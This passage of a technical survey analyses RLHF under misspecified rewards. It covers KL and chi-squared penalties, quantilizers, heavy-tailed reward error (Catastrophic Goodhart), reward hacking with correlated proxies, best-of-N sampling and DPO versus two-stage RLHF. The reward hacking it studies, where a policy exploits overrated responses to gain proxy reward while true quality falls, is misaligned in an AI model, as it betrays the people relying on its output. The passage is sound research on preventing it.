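Theorists in 2026 still assume realizability. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse policy training as well as the reward fit, but they assume the true reward is exactly linear. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend guarantees to a wide family of penalties for learners that collect comparisons as they train. They call it "standard" to assume that the reward class contains $r^*$.

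In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximise one population's reward subject to a minimum average reward for a protected group, using linear rewards. They write that fitting a linear layer on top of a frozen network "does not by itself establish realizability" and that approximation error "need not vanish with more preference data". They add that parts of their analysis would work for any bounded reward model with an error bound that holds at every prompt and response. Such a bound is enough for the constraint because if the protected group's reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, its average under any policy is also off by at most $\varepsilon$, and a designer can compensate by raising the required minimum by $\varepsilon$.

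### Why a KL penalty squares the error

If a reward model $\hat r$ has error at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the $2\varepsilon$ bound from the previous section holds with or without a KL penalty, but the penalty can make the loss much smaller.

A penalty makes the policy change gradually with the rewards, whereas without one a tiny change in the rewards can move all of the policy's probability from one response to another. With $\eta = 1/\beta$, a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. An error of $\varepsilon$ shifts the log odds between two responses by at most $2\eta\varepsilon$, so for small errors the misplaced probability is roughly proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$. Each unit of misplaced probability adds at most about $2\varepsilon$ to the loss, so the total loss is at most of order $\eta\varepsilon^2$.

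The exact calculation starts from an identity that Hong and colleagues use, which holds for each prompt:

$$J(\pi_{r^*}) - J(\pi_{\hat r}) \;=\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_{r^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{2}\,\max_{s}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}\big(\hat r - r^*\big) \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

Here $\pi_s$ ranges over the Gibbs policies for rewards on the line segment between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. The first inequality follows from a second-order Taylor expansion whose first-order term vanishes. The second holds because a quantity between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has variance at most $\varepsilon^2$. The number of responses, the number of features and the data do not appear in the bound.

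In one example, two responses are worth 0.55 and 0.45, the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/2, and the reward model scores both at 0.5, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At $\eta = 10$, the trained policy still chooses each with probability 1/2 and loses 0.0120. The new bound on this loss is 0.0125, and the old bound is 0.1.

The benchmark is also easier to match, because regret compares the learner with the best *penalised* policy. In this example, that policy picks the better response only 73% of the time. Its reward is 0.027 lower than if it always picked the better response, a gap more than twice the loss from modelling error. The loss from modelling error vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero, because both policies then approach the reference policy.

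Because the error is squared, an estimation error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ causes a loss that shrinks like $1/n$. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) uses this to show that, with good coverage and a small enough target loss $\epsilon$, the number of samples needed grows like $\eta/\epsilon$ instead of the usual $1/\epsilon^2$. Its analysis covers both numerical ratings and comparisons. For a learner that gathers its own data over $T$ rounds, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the total regret from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\log T$. Both papers' results assume realizability.

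### A learner that has to find the reward

Hong and colleagues drop that assumption. Their learner has a finite class $\mathcal R$ of $N$ candidate rewards with values between 0 and 1. The best candidate is within $\zeta$ of the truth at every prompt and response, and the learner knows $\zeta$. In each round it does the following:

1. It receives a prompt and fits a candidate $\hat R$ to all past ratings by least squares.
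2. It adds a bonus to the score of each response, larger where the past data say less about it, and clips the total to between 0 and 1.
3. It samples a response from the Gibbs policy for these raised scores and sees a noisy numerical rating of it.

The bonus for response $y$ to prompt $x$ in round $t$ is $\min\{1,\; \kappa\, U_t(x,y) + \zeta\}$, where

$$U_t(x,y) = \sup_{R_1,R_2\in\mathcal R}\frac{|R_1(x,y)-R_2(x,y)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\big(R_1(x_i,y_i)-R_2(x_i,y_i)\big)^2}}.$$

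$U_t$ is large if two candidates that agree on the past data disagree about this response. The multiplier $\kappa$ is of order $\sqrt{\log(NT/\delta)}$, and $\lambda$ sets how closely two candidates must match on past data to count as agreeing. The extra $\zeta$ accounts for the best candidate's error.

This is called *optimism*. The learner scores responses generously when it is uncertain about them, and if a score is too high, the next ratings will correct it. A learner with a fixed dataset gets no new ratings, so it has to be pessimistic instead.

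The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = O\Big(\eta\,\big[\log(NT/\delta)\; d_{\mathrm E} \;+\; T\zeta^2\big]\Big).$$

The *eluder dimension* $d_{\mathrm E}$ is the largest total that $\min\{1, U_t^2\}$ can reach over $T$ rounds. It is roughly the number of times a new response can have a reward that earlier data predict poorly. For a reward that is linear in $d$ features, it is about $d$, up to logarithmic factors. When $\zeta = 0$, the bound reduces to the known bound for the realizable case. Otherwise, the first term shrinks toward zero when averaged over more rounds, but a term of order $\eta\zeta^2$ per round remains.

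If the hidden constant were 1, then $\zeta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 10$ would give a floor of 0.025 per round, a quarter of the 0.1 from the $2\zeta$ bound. The two would be equal at $\eta = 2/\zeta = 40$. At that setting the Gibbs policy can multiply the odds between two responses by up to $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$. The penalty can still matter there, because a response of a few hundred words can easily have a reference probability below $10^{-17}$.

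The constants in the proof are larger and add up to about $16\eta\zeta^2$ per round, which is 0.4 in this example and worse than the simple bound.

### The missing dimension

A more serious problem is that the floor does not depend on the dimension. Lattimore and colleagues showed that, without a KL penalty, a learner with $d$ features may be unable to avoid a loss of order $\zeta\sqrt d$ unless it tries nearly every action. A KL penalty might square that quantity, but it is hard to see how it could remove the $d$.

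The proof gets rid of it in a step that Hong and colleagues assert without working out. After $T$ rounds even the best candidate may have a total squared error of $T\zeta^2$ on the data, so the learner cannot discard candidates that differ from its fit by that much. This forces $\lambda$ to be at least of order $T\zeta^2$. The proof measures the learner's uncertainty by how far apart two surviving candidates can be, and says that the squares of these gaps add up to order $d_{\mathrm E}$. By the definition of $U_t$, however, a squared gap can be as large as $2\lambda U_t^2$. The squares then add up to order $\lambda\, d_{\mathrm E}$, and (with the bonus set directly to the gap plus $\zeta$) the regret bound becomes

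$$O\Big(\eta\, d_{\mathrm E}\,\big[\log(NT/\delta) + T\zeta^2\big]\Big).$$

The hidden-reward construction from the previous section shows that even a cleverer proof could not avoid the extra factor in general. Suppose there are $10^{20}$ possible responses, of which one has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The reference policy is uniform and $\eta = 100$. The best penalised policy concentrates on the good response, and its value is $1 - \ln(10^{20})/100 \approx 0.54$. A learner that has not found the good response scores about zero at best. If the good response is chosen at random, the learner has at most a 10% chance of trying it within $10^{19}$ rounds.

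With 3.7 million random features, there is a class of $10^{20}$ linear rewards, one for each response, whose best member is within $\zeta = 0.01$ of the true reward everywhere, whichever response is the good one. After $10^{19}$ rounds, the first term of the published bound is negligible and the second gives a floor of order $\eta\zeta^2 = 0.01$ per round, but the learner loses about 0.54 per round. Using a hundred times as many features would reduce $\zeta$ to 0.001 and the floor to 0.0001 without changing the loss, so no fixed constant can repair the bound.

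So the guarantee is amplified, with a floor of order $\eta\, d_{\mathrm E}\,\zeta^2$. This is $\eta$ times the square of the $\zeta\sqrt d$ from the problem without a penalty (treating $d_{\mathrm E}$ as $d$), and squaring only helps if that number is already small. With 1,000 features and $\eta = 10$, and ignoring constants:

| Largest error of the best candidate, $\zeta$ | Loss without a penalty, $\zeta\sqrt d$ | Floor with a penalty, $\eta d\zeta^2$ |
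|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.003 | 0.095 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.01 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the first two bounds in the last column are vacuous. The penalty starts to improve the bound at about $\zeta = 0.003$. The two columns measure loss against different benchmarks, with and without the penalty, so this comparison is only rough.

None of this affects the $\eta\varepsilon^2/2$ bound, which assumes a reward model that is already accurate everywhere. The factor of $d_{\mathrm E}$ comes from having to find such a model.

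### Several steps

When a system acts over $H$ steps, Hong and colleagues give a bound of order

$$\eta H^2 d_{\mathrm{RL}} + \eta H^3\, T\,\zeta^2$$

over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $d_{\mathrm{RL}}$ adds up the eluder dimensions of the $H$ steps. The meaning of $\zeta$ changes here. At each step the learner fits a target made up of the immediate reward and its own current estimate of what comes after, and some candidate has to be within $\zeta$ of that target in every state and for every action. This is milder than Bellman completeness, which concerns every target that the class could produce, but it is still a condition on the dynamics of the environment as well as on the reward.

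Two of the three factors of $H$ arise because errors accumulate along an episode before they are squared. The third comes from counting $\zeta^2$ once per step. With $H = 10$, $\eta = 10$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, the floor is 25 per episode, although an episode can earn at most 10. Lowering the floor to 1 would require $\zeta = 0.01$, or about 0.0009 with $H = 50$. The proof reuses the faulty step from the one-step case, so these figures are too optimistic for high-dimensional classes. The paper leaves open whether the dependence on $H$ can be improved.

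### What the learner must know and observe

The bound needs $\zeta$ to cover the worst prompt and response. If there is one strange string that every candidate overrates by 0.5, then $\zeta$ is at least 0.5 and $\eta\zeta^2$ is 2.5 at $\eta = 10$, even if the reference policy would almost never produce that string. Hong and colleagues name errors measured on the policy's own outputs, and heavy-tailed errors, as problems for future work. (The next section takes up both.)

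The learner also needs $\zeta$ as an input, because $\zeta$ determines how badly a candidate may fit the past ratings before it can be safely discarded. If the value is too small, the learner may discard the best candidate. When $\zeta$ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with different guesses, much as Foster and colleagues did without a KL penalty. Any copy whose guess is at least the true $\zeta$ keeps its guarantee. Hong and colleagues make this suggestion only in a remark, and their theorems assume that $\zeta$ is known. Any regret added by choosing between the copies matters more with the KL penalty, because an extra term of order $\sqrt T$ would wipe out the logarithmic regret that the penalty makes possible.

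The theorem assumes that annotators rate responses, but companies that use RLHF usually ask them to compare responses instead. This is the largest gap between the theorem and practice, and Hong and colleagues leave comparisons to future work.

Part of the argument would carry over to a learner that receives comparisons. Wu and colleagues prove a similar squared-error inequality for this setting, and for the KL penalty that inequality does not itself need realizability. They need realizability to show that the fitted reward is accurate. A candidate within $\zeta$ of the true reward estimates the difference in reward between two responses to within $2\zeta$. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so its predicted choice probabilities are off by at most $\zeta/2$, or 2.5 percentage points at $\zeta = 0.05$. An extension to comparisons therefore looks feasible if people choose by the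 Bradley–Terry rule.

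## Does staying close to a reference policy protect against larger reward errors?

The bounds in the previous section need a reward model that is accurate on every response, and a single badly overrated response can make them useless. Some methods allow for such errors by limiting how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy. If the reference policy almost never produces an overrated response, a policy close to it should rarely produce it either, though how rarely depends on how closeness is defined.

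### A cap on how much likelier any response becomes

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 paper. It starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by a proxy objective and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. An action outside that fraction has probability zero, and one inside it has at most $1/q$ times its base probability. For any harm $h(a) \ge 0$, the quantilizer's distribution $Q$ therefore satisfies

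$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a) = \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[h].$$

The bound does not depend on the proxy, so it holds however wrong the proxy is. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the factors as 10 for a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% and 100 for one that samples from the top 1%. If one in 100,000 responses from the base distribution contains dangerous instructions, then at most one in 1,000 will when sampling from its top 1%.

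The harm does have to be non-negative, which rules out some objectives. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true objective as the proxy plus an unknown remainder $I$. The remainder can be arbitrarily bad, but it needs an upper limit $c$. If it averages at least $-k$ under the base distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[I] \;\ge\; -\frac{k + (1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

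Suppose the proxy ignores something worth +100 in half of the base actions and −100 in the other half. Its average value is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the proxy ranks the bad half highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ always picks from that half and loses 100, the most the bound allows. Carey proves that if the ignored value has no upper limit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

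The price is performance. If proxy scores under the base distribution follow a bell curve, the trade-off looks like this:

| Sample from the top | Harm, as a multiple of the base | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most 10 | 1.8 |
| 1% | At most 100 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | At most 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | At most 10,000 | 4.0 |

Each further tenfold increase in the permitted harm brings a smaller benefit. Still, Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee under the same assumptions. If the system quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply, so 20 steps at $q = 0.1$ allow a factor of $10^{20}$ for the whole sequence. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

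Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the true aim was to keep going and cover distance. Reinforcement learners gamed the proxy in all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, sampling from the top 1% clearly helped the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games.

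All of this assumes a safe base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, but leaves open how to obtain a base distribution that can be trusted.

### KL penalties and the tail of the error

RLHF normally uses a KL penalty instead of a cap. The Gibbs formula turns a limit on the KL divergence into a bound on the average of any quantity $X$. For every $t > 0$,

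$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \;\le\; \frac1t\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{tX}\big]\Big).$$

Let $X$ be the reward model's error, the learned reward minus the true reward. If $X$ is normally distributed under the reference policy with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the best choice of $t$ gives an upper bound of $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on a policy's average error. At a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the average error is therefore at most about $4.5s$.

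The bound is infinite if $X$ is *heavy-tailed*, which means that $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ goes to infinity with $x$ for every $t > 0$. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that no finite bound exists in that case. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has an average learned reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$. If the true reward is light-tailed, any gain in its average over the reference policy shrinks to zero under such policies as the divergence goes to zero. Neither result assumes that the error is independent of the true reward.

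The construction gives a tiny probability to enormous errors. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, for $x \ge 1$, so an error above a million has probability $10^{-18}$. Raising that probability to $10^{-5}$ adds about 15 to the average learned reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. The new policy behaves exactly like the reference policy on 99.999% of occasions. Rarer and larger errors can add more reward for the same KL divergence, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however heavy the penalty. Training will not necessarily find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics.

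With light-tailed error the result can be good. If the error $X$ and the true reward $V$ are independent under the reference policy, the Gibbs factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. The true reward then has the same distribution as if the reward model had been perfect. Kwa and colleagues conclude that when $V$ has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as the penalty weakens. (The exponential averages have to be finite for this. A tail like $e^{-x}$ counts as light, but the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite for $\beta \le 1$.)

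Independence matters a great deal here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ follows a standard bell curve and the error is zero on average at every level of $V$. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero elsewhere. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors. Selecting for ever higher scores never gets the average of $V$ above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but within the middling band a higher $V$ still helps.)

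Heavy-tailed error can also erase the gains from quantilizing, although the bound on harm still holds. Keeping only responses that score above a threshold is the same as quantilizing, and Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true reward falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. Suppose half of the responses are worth 1 and half are worth 0, with the $x^{-3}$ error from before. The top 56% by score have an average true reward of 0.89, the top 8% have 0.77, and the top millionth have 0.51, close to the base average of 0.5.

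Kwa and colleagues examined whether the scores of two real reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, are heavy-tailed. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama 7B chat model were close to a bell curve. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were also close to a bell curve, but Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous.

They also searched for strings that Starling overrates. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.026, a very small gain for moving that far from the reference policy. So these two models are probably light-tailed in the range that matters for optimization. But the search covered a tiny part of the space, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its error is light-tailed. It also doesn't show that the error is independent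 of true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the two explains why RLHF can still lower true quality.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, but a KL penalty can still fail. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three completions. Users would accept them 90%, 60% and 40% of the time, and the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The learned reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that is strongest in the third completion. This gives scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst completion narrowly comes first. Working out the Gibbs policy for different penalties gives:

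| Weight on the KL penalty, $\beta$ | Share of the worst completion | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 74.3% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 82.4% |
| 0.035 | 7% | 86.2% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 78.4% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 55.5% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 40% |

A moderate penalty helps. Training produces a policy worse than the reference policy only when $\beta$ is below about 0.0083. But the learned reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls throughout the table, so a developer who sees only that reward cannot tell when to stop lowering $\beta$.

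The error can also be much rarer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy can make a response up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, or about 500 million times at $\beta = 0.05$. The earlier reward model, with an average error of 0.001, gives a score of 1 to the 0.1% of responses that are worthless. If it correctly scores all the others at 0.5, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the odds of a worthless response rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The share of worthless responses goes from 0.1% to 96%, and the true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.02. In general, flawed responses become the majority once their reference probability exceeds about $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is their advantage in score.

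Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for a given data distribution, a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high, and similar problems persist with regularised policies. A good score on held-out data is therefore not enough to guarantee low regret, because how low the error must be depends on the data distribution and the regularisation penalty.

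### Chi-squared penalties

The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - 1\Big].$$

If a response becomes a million times more likely, it adds about 14 to the KL divergence per unit of its new probability, and about a million to the chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared also suits the way developers usually measure reward error. If the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi|\hat r - r^*| \le \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. This bound requires no assumption about tails beyond a finite $\varepsilon$.

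*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a looser measure of error. It requires only that the proxy and the true reward have some correlation $\rho > 0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, so elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. It defines *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. Gans's example fits this definition, with a correlation of 0.88.

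Let $g$ be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and $G$ the gain in true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

provided the policy never goes where the reference policy never goes. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that fits the correlation and obtain

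$$G \;\ge\; \rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

We can write the true reward as $\rho$ times the proxy plus an uncorrelated remainder. Moving from the reference policy by $g$ in the direction of the proxy does no harm through the remainder, so only the rest of the movement, $\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$, can lower the true reward. Liu and colleagues' bound is always at least as large as the other bound, but both are positive in exactly the same cases, when $g^2/\chi^2 > 1-\rho^2$.

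In Gans's example with $\beta = 0.1$, the chi-squared divergence is 0.36. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a gain of 5.6 percentage points in acceptance, and Liu and colleagues' guarantees 8.1, which is the actual gain. With $\beta = 0.005$, the divergence is 23 and both bounds are negative, so they correctly guarantee no gain for a policy that loses 19 points. However, using either bound requires knowing $\rho$, a correlation with the true reward that nobody can measure without having that reward.

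For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in *occupancy*, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. Small changes in behaviour at each step can lead somewhere very different. In their blood-glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes the patient far outside the healthy range. They tested the penalties in five environments. The chatbot's "true" reward came from a larger reward model than the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method:

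| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as on actions | 16.94 |

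Any penalty is far better than none, but the case for chi-squared over KL is weaker than the theory suggests. For glucose, nearly all of the improvement came from penalising occupancy rather than actions. For the chatbot, where occupancy and action penalties coincide, chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between runs with KL. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

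Liu and colleagues trained policies directly against the worst reward that fits the correlation. In the same five environments, these policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their true reward was competitive. The earlier method estimates occupancy ratios with a second neural network. Liu and colleagues found that this network was trained too little in the earlier experiments, which let policies visit states that the reference policy never reaches, where the theorem gives no protection. Training the network for longer reduced these visits and improved the worst case.

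### Best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. As noted earlier, this makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the quantilizer's bound on harm applies with $1/q = N$.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much true reward it loses. They measure the reward model's error by its root-mean-square $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy, separately for each prompt. Their coverage measure for a benchmark policy $\pi^*$ is $C = 1 + \chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, an average ratio instead of the largest one. They prove that every method that relies on the reward model loses at least $\frac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ in some cases. For best-of-$N$ with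 rewards between 0 and 1 and $N$ large enough, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second term rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Even with the best $N$, the loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

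Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that maximises the learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty. That policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm draws one batch of responses to estimate $\lambda$, then goes through a second batch and accepts each response with a probability proportional to this factor. The loss is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Unlike best-of-$N$, it keeps its guarantee however many responses it draws, although the best setting of $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$.

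With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 16$, the lower bound is 0.01. Ignoring constants, the pessimistic method loses 0.04, and best-of-$N$ loses 0.19 at its best setting of about 380 samples. At 10,000 samples, the bound for best-of-$N$ is vacuous. Best-of-$N$ does nearly as well as the pessimistic method if the benchmark's *largest* ratio is also small, but the largest ratio can be exponentially larger than the average.

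The factor grows linearly with the reward, not exponentially as it does with KL. For rewards between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed $1 + 1/\beta$, or 21 at $\beta = 0.05$. In the earlier example, KL training raised the share of worthless responses from 0.1% to 96%, while the chi-squared policy with the same $\beta$ raises it to 1.1%. This comparison is only indicative, because the same $\beta$ does not make the two penalties equally strong. The chi-squared policy would also have raised the share to only 1.1% if those rare responses had really been worth 1.

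Huang and colleagues tested best-of-$N$ and the pessimistic method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an OASST reward model and several reference policies. Best-of-$N$'s accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, although the learned reward remained high. The pessimistic method did not show this decline. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) had already argued in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL penalties are too weak to prevent overfitting when training on a fixed set of comparisons, and proposed a chi-squared method that provably protects against it.

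### What each limit guarantees

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 in 22,026 responses has a KL divergence of 10 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. Other policies with the same KL or chi-squared divergence can do more damage. Suppose the reward model badly overrates a set of responses. The table gives the highest probability that a policy can put on that set within each limit:

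| Probability of the set under the reference policy | Ratio of at most 22,026 | Chi-squared of at most 22,025 | KL of at most 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.2% | 15% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.002% | 0.5% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000002% | 0.015% | 39% |

With a cap on the ratio, the damage shrinks in proportion to the flaw's reference probability, so a small average error is enough to keep the damage small. Under a chi-squared limit, the damage shrinks with the square root of that probability, and the relevant error is the root-mean-square. Both guarantees count as amplified, with a multiplier the designer sets. Under a KL limit, the damage shrinks only logarithmically. In this example, it falls below 10% only if the flaw's reference probability is about $10^{-45}$ or less. If the reward error is heavy-tailed, the KL guarantee fails. The learned reward can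 then grow without limit even as the KL divergence goes to zero, while a light-tailed true reward ends up no higher than under the reference policy.

Each limit also applies to rare, excellent responses. A ratio cap of 22,026 holds a one-in-a-billion response to a probability of at most about 0.002%, whether that response is a mistake or an insight. The limits therefore reduce performance least when the reference policy already produces good responses fairly often, and most when developers want the trained system to do things the reference policy almost never does.

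## Is two-stage RLHF or direct preference optimisation more robust to a restricted model class?

Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model before training the policy, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. If the reward and policy classes each contain their target and data are unlimited, the two methods give the same policy. Under misspecification they can differ, because restricting the policy class in DPO also restricts the rewards the learner can represent.

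### How DPO removes the reward model

Rearranging the Gibbs formula gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two responses. Any policy $\pi$ therefore has an *implied reward*, $\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, making a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy gives it an implied reward of 0.23. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to minimise

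$$-\sum \log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y^+) - \hat r_\pi(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected.

If the policy class contains every possible policy, the implied rewards include every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. A real network can express only some of them. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that the class contains the Gibbs policy for every bounded reward, and remark that even the derivation of the DPO loss needs this. Under that assumption, they quote a bound on DPO's regret of order

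$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,R^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

for $N$ comparisons and rewards of at most $R$. Here $C$ is the largest *average* ratio, over policies in $\Pi$, between a policy's probabilities and those of the data. The bound has no term for a policy class that is too small. (It is also loose: at $R = 5$, the factor $e^{4R}$ is about 500 million.)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also holds only if the RLHF optimum makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. I don't think the algebra needs this. Suppose the reference policy makes the worse of two responses 20 times as likely as the better one, the better one's reward is 1 higher, and $\beta = 1$. RLHF reduces the odds to about 7.4 to 1, still in favour of the worse response. With unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons, DPO reaches the same odds.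 The KL penalty can therefore leave the worse response more likely under both methods.

### Four combinations of reward class and policy class

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. There are four cases, depending on whether the reward class and the policy class each contain their target. One of the paper's constructions, with small changes, can illustrate all four.

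There are three responses with true rewards (12, 12, 0), the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta = 1$. The restricted class contains only rewards of the form $(a, b, \frac{a+b}{2})$ with $a$ and $b$ at most 4 apart, or the Gibbs policies for those rewards. So a learner can put the first response above the worthless third only by putting the second below it. Working out the true objective $J$, including the KL penalty, gives:

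| Reward class | Policy class | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 9.93 | 8.00 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 8.00 | 11.59 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The reference policy scores 8.00.

When only the policy class is restricted, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in that class. That policy gives one good response a probability of 87%, the other good response 1.6% and the worthless one 12%. In DPO, the policy must also predict people's comparisons. People choose between the two good responses at random and almost always prefer either of them to the worthless one. No policy in the restricted class fits all of these preferences, and the best fit is the unchanged reference policy.

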